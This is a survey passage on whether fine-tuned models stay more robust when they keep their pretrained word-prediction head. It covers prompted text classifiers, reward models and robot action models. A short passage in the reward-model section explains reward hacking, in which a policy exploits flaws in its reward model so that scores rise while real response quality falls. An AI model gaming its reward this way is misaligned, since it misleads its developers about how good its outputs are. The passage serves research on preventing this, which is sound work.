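| Larger head | Features move less for the same change in scores | Rescaling heads changed feature movement as predicted | Small movement didn't make LP-FT robust for Nam and colleagues |
| Contrast within a class | Detailed captions help, bare class names don't | Richer captions helped, extra templates didn't | Can't explain FLYP's lead with class names |
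| Images and text stay aligned | Preserving their similarities preserves OOD accuracy | Lipsum-FT's gains | Works with cross-entropy and a frozen text encoder |
| Biased scores | Raising the scores of missing classes restores accuracy | Mai and colleagues' corrections | Doesn't apply when every class appears in training |

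## Do text models stay more robust when they keep their word-prediction head?

A language model that answers through a prompt can often do the task before fine-tuning, as CLIP can with its zero-shot head. In experiments from 2021 to 2023, fine-tuning with prompts usually made models somewhat more robust than fine-tuning with a new head when labelled examples were scarce, but the advantage tended to fade as the training set grew. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the two approaches reach similar accuracy in models with billions of weights. These studies don't compare the approaches under distribution shift, so the small-data advantage in robustness remains untested in current models.

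### One review, two output layers

*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "this was probably the best pizza in entire city" as an example of positive sentiment. Suppose the model is RoBERTa-base, which represents each token with 768 features.

A new head classifies a text using the features of a special token that stands for the whole text. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual head for RoBERTa, which multiplies these features by a 768 × 768 matrix and then by a 768 × 2 matrix. Together, the matrices add 591,360 random weights, not counting biases. For BERT, an older model of the same kind, the new head is only the 768 × 2 matrix, or 1,536 weights. Before training, either head gives each of the two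 classes a probability of about 50%.

With a prompt, as in Malladi and colleagues' experiments, the model reads the same sentence followed by "It was" and a blank. The word-prediction layer's scores $s$ for "great" and "terrible" then give the probability of each class:

$$p(\text{positive})=\frac{e^{s_{\text{great}}}}{e^{s_{\text{great}}}+e^{s_{\text{terrible}}}}$$

Before any fine-tuning, a model that scores "great" at 9 and "terrible" at 6 gives the review a 95% probability of being positive. This method adds no parameters.

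The word-prediction head computes each word's score from the features at the blank and a stored vector for that word. The vectors for "great" and "terrible" therefore work like a ready-made two-class head, and the fine-tuning loss is still cross-entropy. When a prompt does better than a new head, it may be only because the new head started with random weights.

Question answering offers a similar choice. If the answer is a phrase in a given passage, a span-prediction head can score every token as the possible start or end of the answer, which takes 1,536 new weights for a model the size of RoBERTa-base. Alternatively, a prompted model can write the answer as text.

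### An advantage with few examples

In the largest comparison, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. The ID dataset was SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 included questions about news stories, Amazon reviews, medical articles and school textbooks. The OOD score was the average over those 15, and the team based the trend line for effective robustness on fully fine-tuned models.

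In many comparisons, a model's SQuAD score alone determined its out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Among models with span-prediction heads, the relationship between the two scores was the same across architectures, and model size made little difference to it within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Training only a small share of the weights didn't noticeably improve robustness, and neither did two methods designed to do so.

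Among models fine-tuned on a few examples, those with span-prediction heads stayed close to the line, while those that generated their answers were above it. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that reusing the existing weights lets a model keep some of its zero-shot robustness. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were further above the line than the other few-shot prompt models, but they were also larger, so size could explain part of the difference.

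The effective robustness of the GPT models fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The paper is less clear about training on the full dataset. Its summary lists only zero-shot models, in-context learning (putting solved examples in the prompt without changing any weights) and few-shot prompt fine-tuning as exceptions to the trend. This implies that prompt fine-tuning on all of SQuAD gives no advantage, but a later passage describes prompt fine-tuning as more robust without distinguishing few-shot from full-data training.

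High effective robustness also didn't guarantee better out-of-distribution answers. The model with the best SQuAD score beat the best in-context learner by more than 10 points on SQuAD and did about as well on the other datasets.

### How quickly the advantage fades

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on training sets of many sizes, choosing the settings separately for each size. They compared out-of-distribution accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy. The tasks were sentiment classification and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

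Prompts improved average robustness only when training data was scarce. The advantage disappeared by about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for inference, and even with fewer examples it didn't appear on every test. After training on the inference dataset MNLI, prompt models needed less data than models with a new head to reach the same in-distribution accuracy, but they were no more robust on SNLI, a similar dataset.

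Liu and colleagues also found that zero-shot BERT was no more robust, and sometimes less robust, than the trend among prompt-tuned models would predict for its ID accuracy. In the question-answering results, by contrast, models that had seen no SQuAD examples were among the most robust.

Raman and colleagues still found an advantage for prompts at 1,000 examples. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on each of five sentiment datasets and tested it on all five. Across the 20 tests on a different dataset, average accuracy was 89.2% for prompts, 87.4% for LP-FT and 86.7% for a random head. The three methods were within half a point of each other on in-distribution data, so the prompt models had higher effective robustness.

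Head size may explain why the advantage lasted longer here. RoBERTa's usual head has almost 400 times as many random weights as BERT's, so the prompted model was compared with a weaker baseline. Some of the shifts were also very mild. For example, models trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews did better on SST-2, another set of film reviews, than models trained on SST-2.

### Prompts don't prevent shortcuts

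A model can often guess correctly whether one sentence implies another from how many words they share. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a prompt keeps a model from relying on this overlap. One of their examples is "The managers near the scientist resigned", which doesn't imply "The scientist resigned" even though it contains every word of that sentence.

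They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 512 examples per class from MNLI, SNLI and QQP, a dataset of duplicate questions. Each dataset has a challenge set with many pairs that break the word-overlap rule: HANS for MNLI, Scramble for SNLI and PAWS for QQP. Scores are F1 for QQP and PAWS, and accuracy for the rest.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
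| New head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned with a weight penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning the prompt model made it much better at the task but worse on all three challenge sets. On one part of HANS, its accuracy dropped below 10% on pairs that break the rule and reached 100% on pairs that follow it.

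The prompt model beat the new head on every challenge set, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. But it was also 1.2 to 2.9 points better on the ordinary tests, so most of this lead could come from learning the task better. Penalising changes to the pretrained weights, much as L2-SP does for CLIP, improved robustness more than keeping the word-prediction head did. It raised the challenge scores by 5 to 8 points and lowered the ordinary scores by at most 1.6.

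More training data doesn't always make models rely more on the shortcut. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used a prompt to fine-tune OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. As they added training examples, the smallest models improved on in-distribution data but still did poorly on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both.

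Mosbach and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt to fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head on 16 examples from RTE, another inference dataset, and the prompt did better overall. But they chose each run's checkpoint by OOD accuracy, which makes both methods look more robust than they would be in practice. When they chose by ID accuracy, only the largest models fine-tuned with a prompt did well on HANS after training on 16 examples.

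### Attacks on the text

Adversarial attacks on text replace words with near-synonyms or misspell them until the model changes its answer. Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on full datasets and attacked it with TextFooler, which uses near-synonyms. The datasets included BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and AG News (news stories to sort by topic).

| Accuracy under attack (%) | BoolQ | AG News |
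|---|---|---|
| New head with two layers | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| New head with one layer | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| LP-FT with one layer | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| One prompt | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Average of four prompts | 42.9 | 51.4 |

The full method, which averages the scores from four prompts, beat the usual two-layer head by 15 points on BoolQ. But removing the random 768 × 768 matrix from that head, without using any prompt, gained 9 points, slightly more than a single prompt gained. On AG News, a single prompt beat this smaller head by about 2 points. Much of the apparent benefit of the word-prediction layer therefore came from having fewer random weights and from averaging several prompts.

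Raman and colleagues also attribute the advantage of prompts to their match with the pretraining task, because prompts had no advantage when the network had not been pretrained. That test can't separate this explanation from the other one, that a random head damages pretrained features, because a network without pretraining has no such features to damage.

In another experiment, they replaced the label words with unrelated names such as "jack" and "john", which made the model's initial answers useless. Accuracy under attack on BoolQ barely changed, at 42.1%. This result is harder to explain, but it shows that with enough training data, a prompt can improve robustness to attacks even if the model can't do the task at the start.

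Nookala and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about prompts. They fine-tuned ALBERT, another model that fills in missing words, and tested it on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial examples that people had checked. These are averages over six tasks:

| Method | Labelled examples | Ordinary score | Adversarial score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head | All | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35% |
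| New head | 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23% |
| One prompt, with solved examples | 64 per class | 81.4 | 51.3 | 37% |
| Several prompts | 64 per class | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27% |
| Prompt, plus unlabelled text | 64 per class | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28% |

They judged robustness by the relative drop in score, which makes the single prompt look much worse than a new head trained on the same amount of data. But the head's drop is small mainly because its ordinary score is so low. The prompt scored 15 points higher than the head on ordinary examples and about the same on adversarial ones. Using several prompts gained about 6 points on the adversarial examples, which fits the benefit of averaging on BoolQ.

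### Models with billions of weights

These studies mostly used models that are now old and small. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 language models on five multiple-choice tests in three ways:

- A new head gives each possible answer a single score, as many reward models do.
- The word-prediction layer picks a letter after the model reads all the options.
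- The model trains on the text of the correct answer with the ordinary next-token loss, then picks the answer it finds most probable.

Averaging their results over the five tests gives:

| Accuracy (%) | New head | Answer letter | Text of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 76.8 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 85.6 | 84.5 | 71.6 |
| 4 billion | 90.9 | 91.0 | 76.0 |
| 8 billion | 92.7 | 93.2 | 79.8 |

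The new head was better in the smallest models, but at 4 and 8 billion parameters it didn't differ significantly from the answer-letter method on any test. The last method, which is the closest to pretraining, did far worse because it never trains the model to rank wrong answers below the right one. Matching the pretraining loss more closely can therefore greatly reduce ordinary accuracy.

The random head may have done little damage here because it was tiny, with 1,024 weights in the smallest model. Sood and Savelka also used LoRA, so the original weights stayed frozen. The two methods differ in more than the output layer, since the new head scores each answer separately while the letter method shows the model all the options at once.

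Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared adding a new head with having the model write the label, using two patent datasets. Their main comparisons showed no statistically significant difference on either dataset (p = 0.24 and 0.51). But on the dataset with one label per patent, a small Llama model already trained to follow instructions scored 0.80 when it wrote the label and only 0.60 with a new head, because training with the new head didn't converge.

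Both studies report mainly ID tests. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, did test under shift, but all their models kept the word-prediction layer. They fine-tuned OPT and a newer family, OLMo2, on 128 inference examples and tested each model on seven other datasets where guessing scores 50%. These are results for the largest models after training on SNLI:

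| Accuracy (%) | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

Keeping the word-prediction layer doesn't ensure robustness, since OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS. Which model is more robust also depends on the test dataset. After accounting for ID accuracy, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's performance on one shifted dataset and its performance on another. A fair comparison of heads and prompts would therefore need several OOD datasets and a new head small enough that it isn't too easy to beat.

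### New labels and lost language ability

A classification head trained on two classes can't predict a third, whereas a model that keeps its word-prediction head can be given the new class in a prompt. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. This improved performance on new tasks in related domains. But the models sometimes failed to follow prompts that contained completely different questions about texts from a familiar domain. Mixing in general instruction-following data reduced these failures.

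Fine-tuning can also weaken this flexibility. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning tended to reduce performance on labels absent from training, and that prompting without fine-tuning did best on out-of-distribution data. *CLSGen* (2026) found that training a language model only to classify made its generated text worse from the start.

A model that writes out its labels can occasionally invent one. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gave labels outside the permitted set for 100 of 39,172 test examples. Most of the invented labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue", but a system with fixed categories can't use them.

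### Predicting the whole text

When a model learns to write a label, the loss usually covers only the label's few tokens. A shortcut that predicts those tokens is enough to bring the loss down. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reversed the task. They put the label $y$ first and trained the model to predict every token $x_i$ of the text that follows. To classify a new text, the model tries each label and chooses the one with the highest total:

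$$\log p(y)+\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\,y)$$

This is closer to language-model pretraining than predicting a one-word answer is. To lower the loss, the model has to learn about the whole text, not just the easiest cue.

On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the method scored 61.4% on the group of comments where it did worst, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary classifier. However, its overall accuracy was much lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%. Simply training an ordinary classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments achieved more than half of the worst-group gain, reaching 58.1%, and kept overall accuracy at 90.1%.

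Li and colleagues trained all these models from scratch, so their result concerns which cues models learn under a given loss, not whether fine-tuning preserves pretrained features. The amount of data may also matter. Older theory about simple linear models predicts that generative classifiers learn from fewer examples but end with a higher error. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, found that this trade-off also appears in transformers, though its form depends on the architecture and training method.

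## Should a reward model get a scoring head or answer in words?

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes responses, a reward model scores each one, and the chat model learns to write responses that score higher. The reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned on pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. It can produce its score through a new head or through its existing word-prediction layer, so the choice is much the same as for a text classifier.

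In the most direct comparison, a new scoring head and a one-word verdict are about equally accurate on reworded responses, and neither is consistently better on new subjects. Judges that write out their reasoning first do better on hard maths problems, but most of that gain seems to come from the reasoning. A third method, which adds no head and derives the reward from the probability of the response itself, is the least robust to changes of wording.

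OOD accuracy is especially important for a reward model because the policy, the model it is used to train, keeps changing. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the preference data is fixed in advance, so the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike those it learned from. If it overrates some of them, the policy learns to produce more responses like them. The reward model's scores then keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

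### Three ways to produce a score

The usual reward model has a scalar head, a new vector of weights $u$ that starts random. If $h_{x,y}$ are the features at the end of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h_{x,y}$$

Training uses pairs in which $y^+$ is the better response and $y^-$ the worse one:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

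This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. The value of $\sigma$ is the predicted probability that $y^+$ is preferred. If $y^+$ scores 3 and the other response scores 1, this probability is 88%.

A generative judge reads the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of the next token being "Yes":

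$$r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,\text{question})$$

A reward model that answers in words is trained with the ordinary next-token loss to output "Yes" for good responses and "No" for bad ones. Some judge models read two responses together and name the better one.

The third form is the implicit reward of a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model:

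$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that training has made ten times more probable has a reward of 0.23.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that penalty is

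$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. That extra term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss.

Training a reward model with a scalar head replaces both the pretrained output layer and the pretraining loss, while training a generative judge keeps both. DPO keeps the output layer but uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as the scalar head. Comparing a scalar head with DPO's implicit reward therefore tests the effect of changing the output layer while holding the loss fixed.

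### Protecting the features behind a scalar head

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that a random reward head distorts a language model's features, as Kumar and colleagues found for image models. Their method, GRM, keeps the word-prediction head next to the reward head and trains both on the same features:

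$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha L_{\text{text}},\qquad L_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big)$$

The second term rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability. Its weight $\alpha$ is normally 0.01. Two other versions of the text loss, based on DPO, worked about as well with 400,000 training pairs but less well with 40,000.

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss by imagining a reward model trained against a policy that is itself trained to exploit it. In the derivation, the reward fully determines the policy, but in GRM the two are linked only by shared features. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

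They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on different amounts of data. HHH-Alignment tests preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Training distribution (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
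| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Only one result looks like feature distortion. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.7 points below frozen features on HHH-Alignment. The two were level on MT-Bench, and fine-tuning scored higher on both tests with more data.

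GRM still gained 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs, so the text loss must do more than repair the damage that shows up in comparisons with frozen features. Some of the gain may come from less overfitting. Averaging three ordinary reward models, each with its own random head, achieved about half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment, scoring 76.8%, and slightly beat GRM on MT-Bench, scoring 73.7%. Training the reward head first, as in LP-FT, would have tested the random-head explanation more directly, but it isn't among the baselines.

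GRM's default head also has an extra layer that the ordinary model's head lacks. The extra layer doesn't seem to explain the gain, because OOD accuracy was lower when $\alpha$ was zero. When both models had plain linear heads and were trained on 40,000 pairs, adding the text loss raised Mistral 7B's score on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, from 68.2% to 78.3%. With 400,000 pairs the gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 79.5%.

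Yang and colleagues then tested overoptimisation. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled 20,000 pairs, which they used to train "proxy" models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. In one test, a policy wrote up to 405 responses to each prompt and the proxy picked the one it scored highest. With 7B proxies, the average gold score of the chosen responses reached about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary model. In reinforcement learning, the gold scores with ordinary proxies soon began to fall while the proxy scores rose, whereas with GRM both rose. The team ran this second test without the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, and omitting it makes overoptimisation more likely.

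### Implicit rewards depend on the wording

Lin and colleagues compared scalar heads with DPO's implicit reward in three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one preference dataset and tested it on that dataset and five others. The scalar head was more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution comparisons and over 90% of the out-of-distribution ones. Out of distribution, the implicit reward was less accurate by about 3 points on average and 7 points at worst.

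The difference also affected the policies trained with these reward models. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model, using a reward model to label its new responses. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scalar head and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separated changes of wording from changes of subject. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of chat responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They also trained models on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions. Their main comparison was between scalar heads and implicit rewards, but they tested a one-word generative judge as well:

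| Accuracy (%) | Scalar head | One-word verdict | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on chat:** same distribution | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| Maths, from RewardBench | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Maths, from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| Code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| **Trained on maths:** same distribution | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
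| Other maths solutions | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| Chat and code, average | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worst on every test of wording. After training on maths, it fell to chance on maths solutions from another source, while the scalar head got nearly all of them right. But after training on chat, the implicit reward did much better than the scalar head on code and on one of the two maths sets. They tied on the other maths set, so the implicit reward isn't simply better at judging maths. Razin and colleagues leave open why it did better after training on chat.

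Their explanation for the wording results starts from what a single training step does. If the features stay fixed, a step on one pair changes a scalar head's score for another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\;h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is positive and larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the new response has features closer to those of the good response than to those of the bad one, whatever words it uses.

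Suppose the model learns to prefer "yes", with features $(1,0)$, to "no", with features $(-1,0)$. The step moves the head along $(2,0)$. If "certainly" has features $(0.9,0.2)$ and "nope" has $(-0.8,0.1)$, the score of "certainly" rises by $1.8\eta g$ and the score of "nope" falls by $1.6\eta g$, so the scalar head has learned to rank two words that were not in its training data.

With an implicit reward, the same step changes only the output vectors for "yes" and "no". The difference in reward between "certainly" and "nope" stays at exactly zero, so the model ranks them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-word responses with fixed features. In longer responses, the model can do worse than chance, because making "yes" more likely can make other words that could fill the same place, such as "certainly", less likely.

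This happened in a simple experiment in which four small models were trained to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" to answers such as "My judgement: no". On new prompts with the same answers, both kinds of reward model were always right. When the choice was between "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the scalar head was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

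Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that implicit rewards are hard to learn because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scalar head, even though the model couldn't produce any correct routes itself.

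These results are evidence against the idea that an untrained head is the main danger for reward models. A DPO model has no random weights and gives every response a reward of zero before training, but its rewards generalise worse to new wording than those from a model with a random head.

### One-word verdicts

A one-word verdict is much closer to a scalar head than to an implicit reward. As with the label words in a prompted classifier, the output vectors $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ act as a ready-made linear head, and the verdict's log-odds are

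$$\log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}=(w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}})\cdot h$$

Starting from these vectors instead of random weights did not consistently help in Razin and colleagues' experiments. After training on chat, the verdict averaged 66.6% on reworded responses and the scalar head 66.5%. On new subjects, the verdict scored 61.6% and the scalar head 62.1%. After training on maths, the verdict was 7 points worse than the scalar head on other maths solutions but nearly 6 points better on chat and code, where the scalar head was no better than chance. A scalar head adds only a few thousand weights, so, like the small answer-scoring heads in Sood and Savelka's tests, it may do little damage even when those weights start random.

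In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma models to judge solutions to maths and word-list problems. Models that answered with a one-word verdict did about as well as an ordinary classifier or slightly better. But the classifier read its score from a special token in the existing vocabulary, so the comparison didn't test a new head. The generative judge was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved its verdicts on every task. The extra text loss could therefore explain its slight lead, as with GRM.

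*Generative Reward Models* (2024) also found little difference. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a scalar reward model and a trained generative judge both scored about 73–74% on held-out chat preferences. *RRC* (2026), however, trained both kinds of model on the same preference data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that the generative one ranked responses significantly better.

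### Letting the judge reason first

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps by itself comes from models with no reward training. In *Generative Reward Models*, asking the Llama model to reason before judging and combining several such judgements raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 67.8% on the chat preferences and from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the gain can't have come from the training objective.

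After training, reasoning made no difference on the chat preferences. A judge trained with DPO on its own reasoning reached 73.9%, level with the scalar head. The same kind of judge trained to imitate its reasoning with the next-token loss scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained model. So reasoning in words while keeping the pretraining loss was not enough to match a scalar head.

Reasoning helped more in maths. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution gives the price of the pair as $8 because it leaves out the word "each". The classifier scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated the correct price, $16, and scored the solution 0.0015.

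Zhang and colleagues trained their judges only on school-level word problems and then tested them on harder maths. A fixed model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the judge chose one:

| Problems solved (%) | One solution, no judge | Classifier | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school maths | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College maths | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
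| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The reasoning judge's lead grew from half a point on the easiest problems to 3.5 points on the hardest. Most of the improvement over having no judge came from using any trained judge at all.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found larger gains with process reward models, which judge every step of a solution. Their generative model, ThinkPRM, writes a long check of each step before calling it correct or incorrect. They compared it with a classifier built on the same base model. The classifier was trained on 712,000 labelled steps and ThinkPRM on about 8,000, all from maths. ThinkPRM still did better outside maths, by 8% on a set of hard science questions and by 4.5% on programming problems.

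This comparison changes both the training loss and the amount of reasoning. The base model had already learned to reason at length, an ability the classifier never used. ThinkPRM also learned from 1,000 worked checks written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched human labels. The training examples therefore contained much more information than a label for each step.

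*GenPRM* (2025) distinguishes process reward models that answer Yes or No directly from those that reason first. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds. Answering directly worked about as well as the classifier, and reasoning first improved the results substantially. Most of generative judges' advantage in maths therefore seems to come from the reasoning and the worked examples that teach it.

A judge needs its word-prediction layer to write out reasoning, but it can still score with a new head. Zhang and colleagues describe a design by Ankner and colleagues in which the model writes a critique and then a separate scalar head produces the score.

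Reasoning also takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues normally averaged 32 written checks for each solution, so choosing among 32 solutions takes 1,024 checks, while a classifier scores each solution once. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends generative process models mainly where detailed feedback is worth the extra computation. Two newer methods, *CAMEL* (2026) and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), reason at length only when the model's confidence seems low.

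### Ranking responses and training a policy

In 2024, scalar heads compared well with the best general-purpose judges. An 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, and GPT-4, prompted as a judge, scored 85.9%. Current language models are far stronger than that version of GPT-4, so we can infer little about today's judges from these scores. Scalar models are still used as baselines, and *Reason Only When Needed* tests against two.

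Reinforcement learning also depends on more than ranking accuracy, because the size of each score affects how the policy learns. *RRC* found that generative models ranked responses more accurately than scalar heads but were better suited to ranking than to supplying these scores. A scalar head is trained to put responses on a scale, but a generative judge trained on comparisons only has to pick the better response. The probability it assigns to its verdict may therefore be a poor measure of how good a response is.

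Razin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They calculated the average gap between the rewards for the two responses in a pair, relative to the overall spread of rewards. When models trained on maths scored chat and code, the gap was 0.76 for scalar heads and 0.25 for one-word verdicts, although the verdicts were more accurate. Earlier work by Razin and others showed that small differences in reward slow reinforcement learning.

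*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) therefore trains policies with generative judges and compares the results, instead of relying only on accuracy on fixed pairs. Some judges answer immediately, and others think first. The first kind learns by imitating correct answers and the second by reinforcement learning, so the two differ in training method as well as reasoning.

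## Does a new action head cost a robot model its general knowledge?

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into motions. To build one, developers take a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs words, and fine-tune it on recordings of robots doing tasks. Robot data is scarce and narrow, so developers hope the model will retain what it learned in VLM training, such as what an eggplant looks like or what an instruction in Spanish means.

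A new action head can make a robot model lose some of its general knowledge, but so can training with the original head and next-token loss. Experiments that separate the effect of a new head from that of its gradients mostly point to the gradients as the cause. But blocking the gradients isn't always best. In the newest controlled tests, where training also included ordinary vision-language data, robots usually did better without blocking.

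### Two ways to output a motion

A robot arm typically needs seven numbers at each moment: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. One design divides each number's range into bins and assigns a token to each bin. The VLM can then learn to predict motions with its existing word-prediction layer and next-token loss. OpenVLA, a popular open model from 2024, replaces rarely used tokens in the VLM's vocabulary with these action tokens.

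Predicting tokens one at a time is slow, because 50 steps of motion at seven numbers per step take 350 tokens. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that even a model using FAST, a compressed token format, needs about 0.75 seconds to predict one second of motion.

The other design adds an action expert, a smaller network that starts with random weights and outputs continuous numbers. Physical Intelligence's π0 model trains its expert by flow matching, which mixes the correct motion $a$ with random noise $\omega$:

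$$a^\tau=\tau a+(1-\tau)\omega,\qquad L_{\mathrm{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|(\omega-a)-f(a^\tau)\|^2$$

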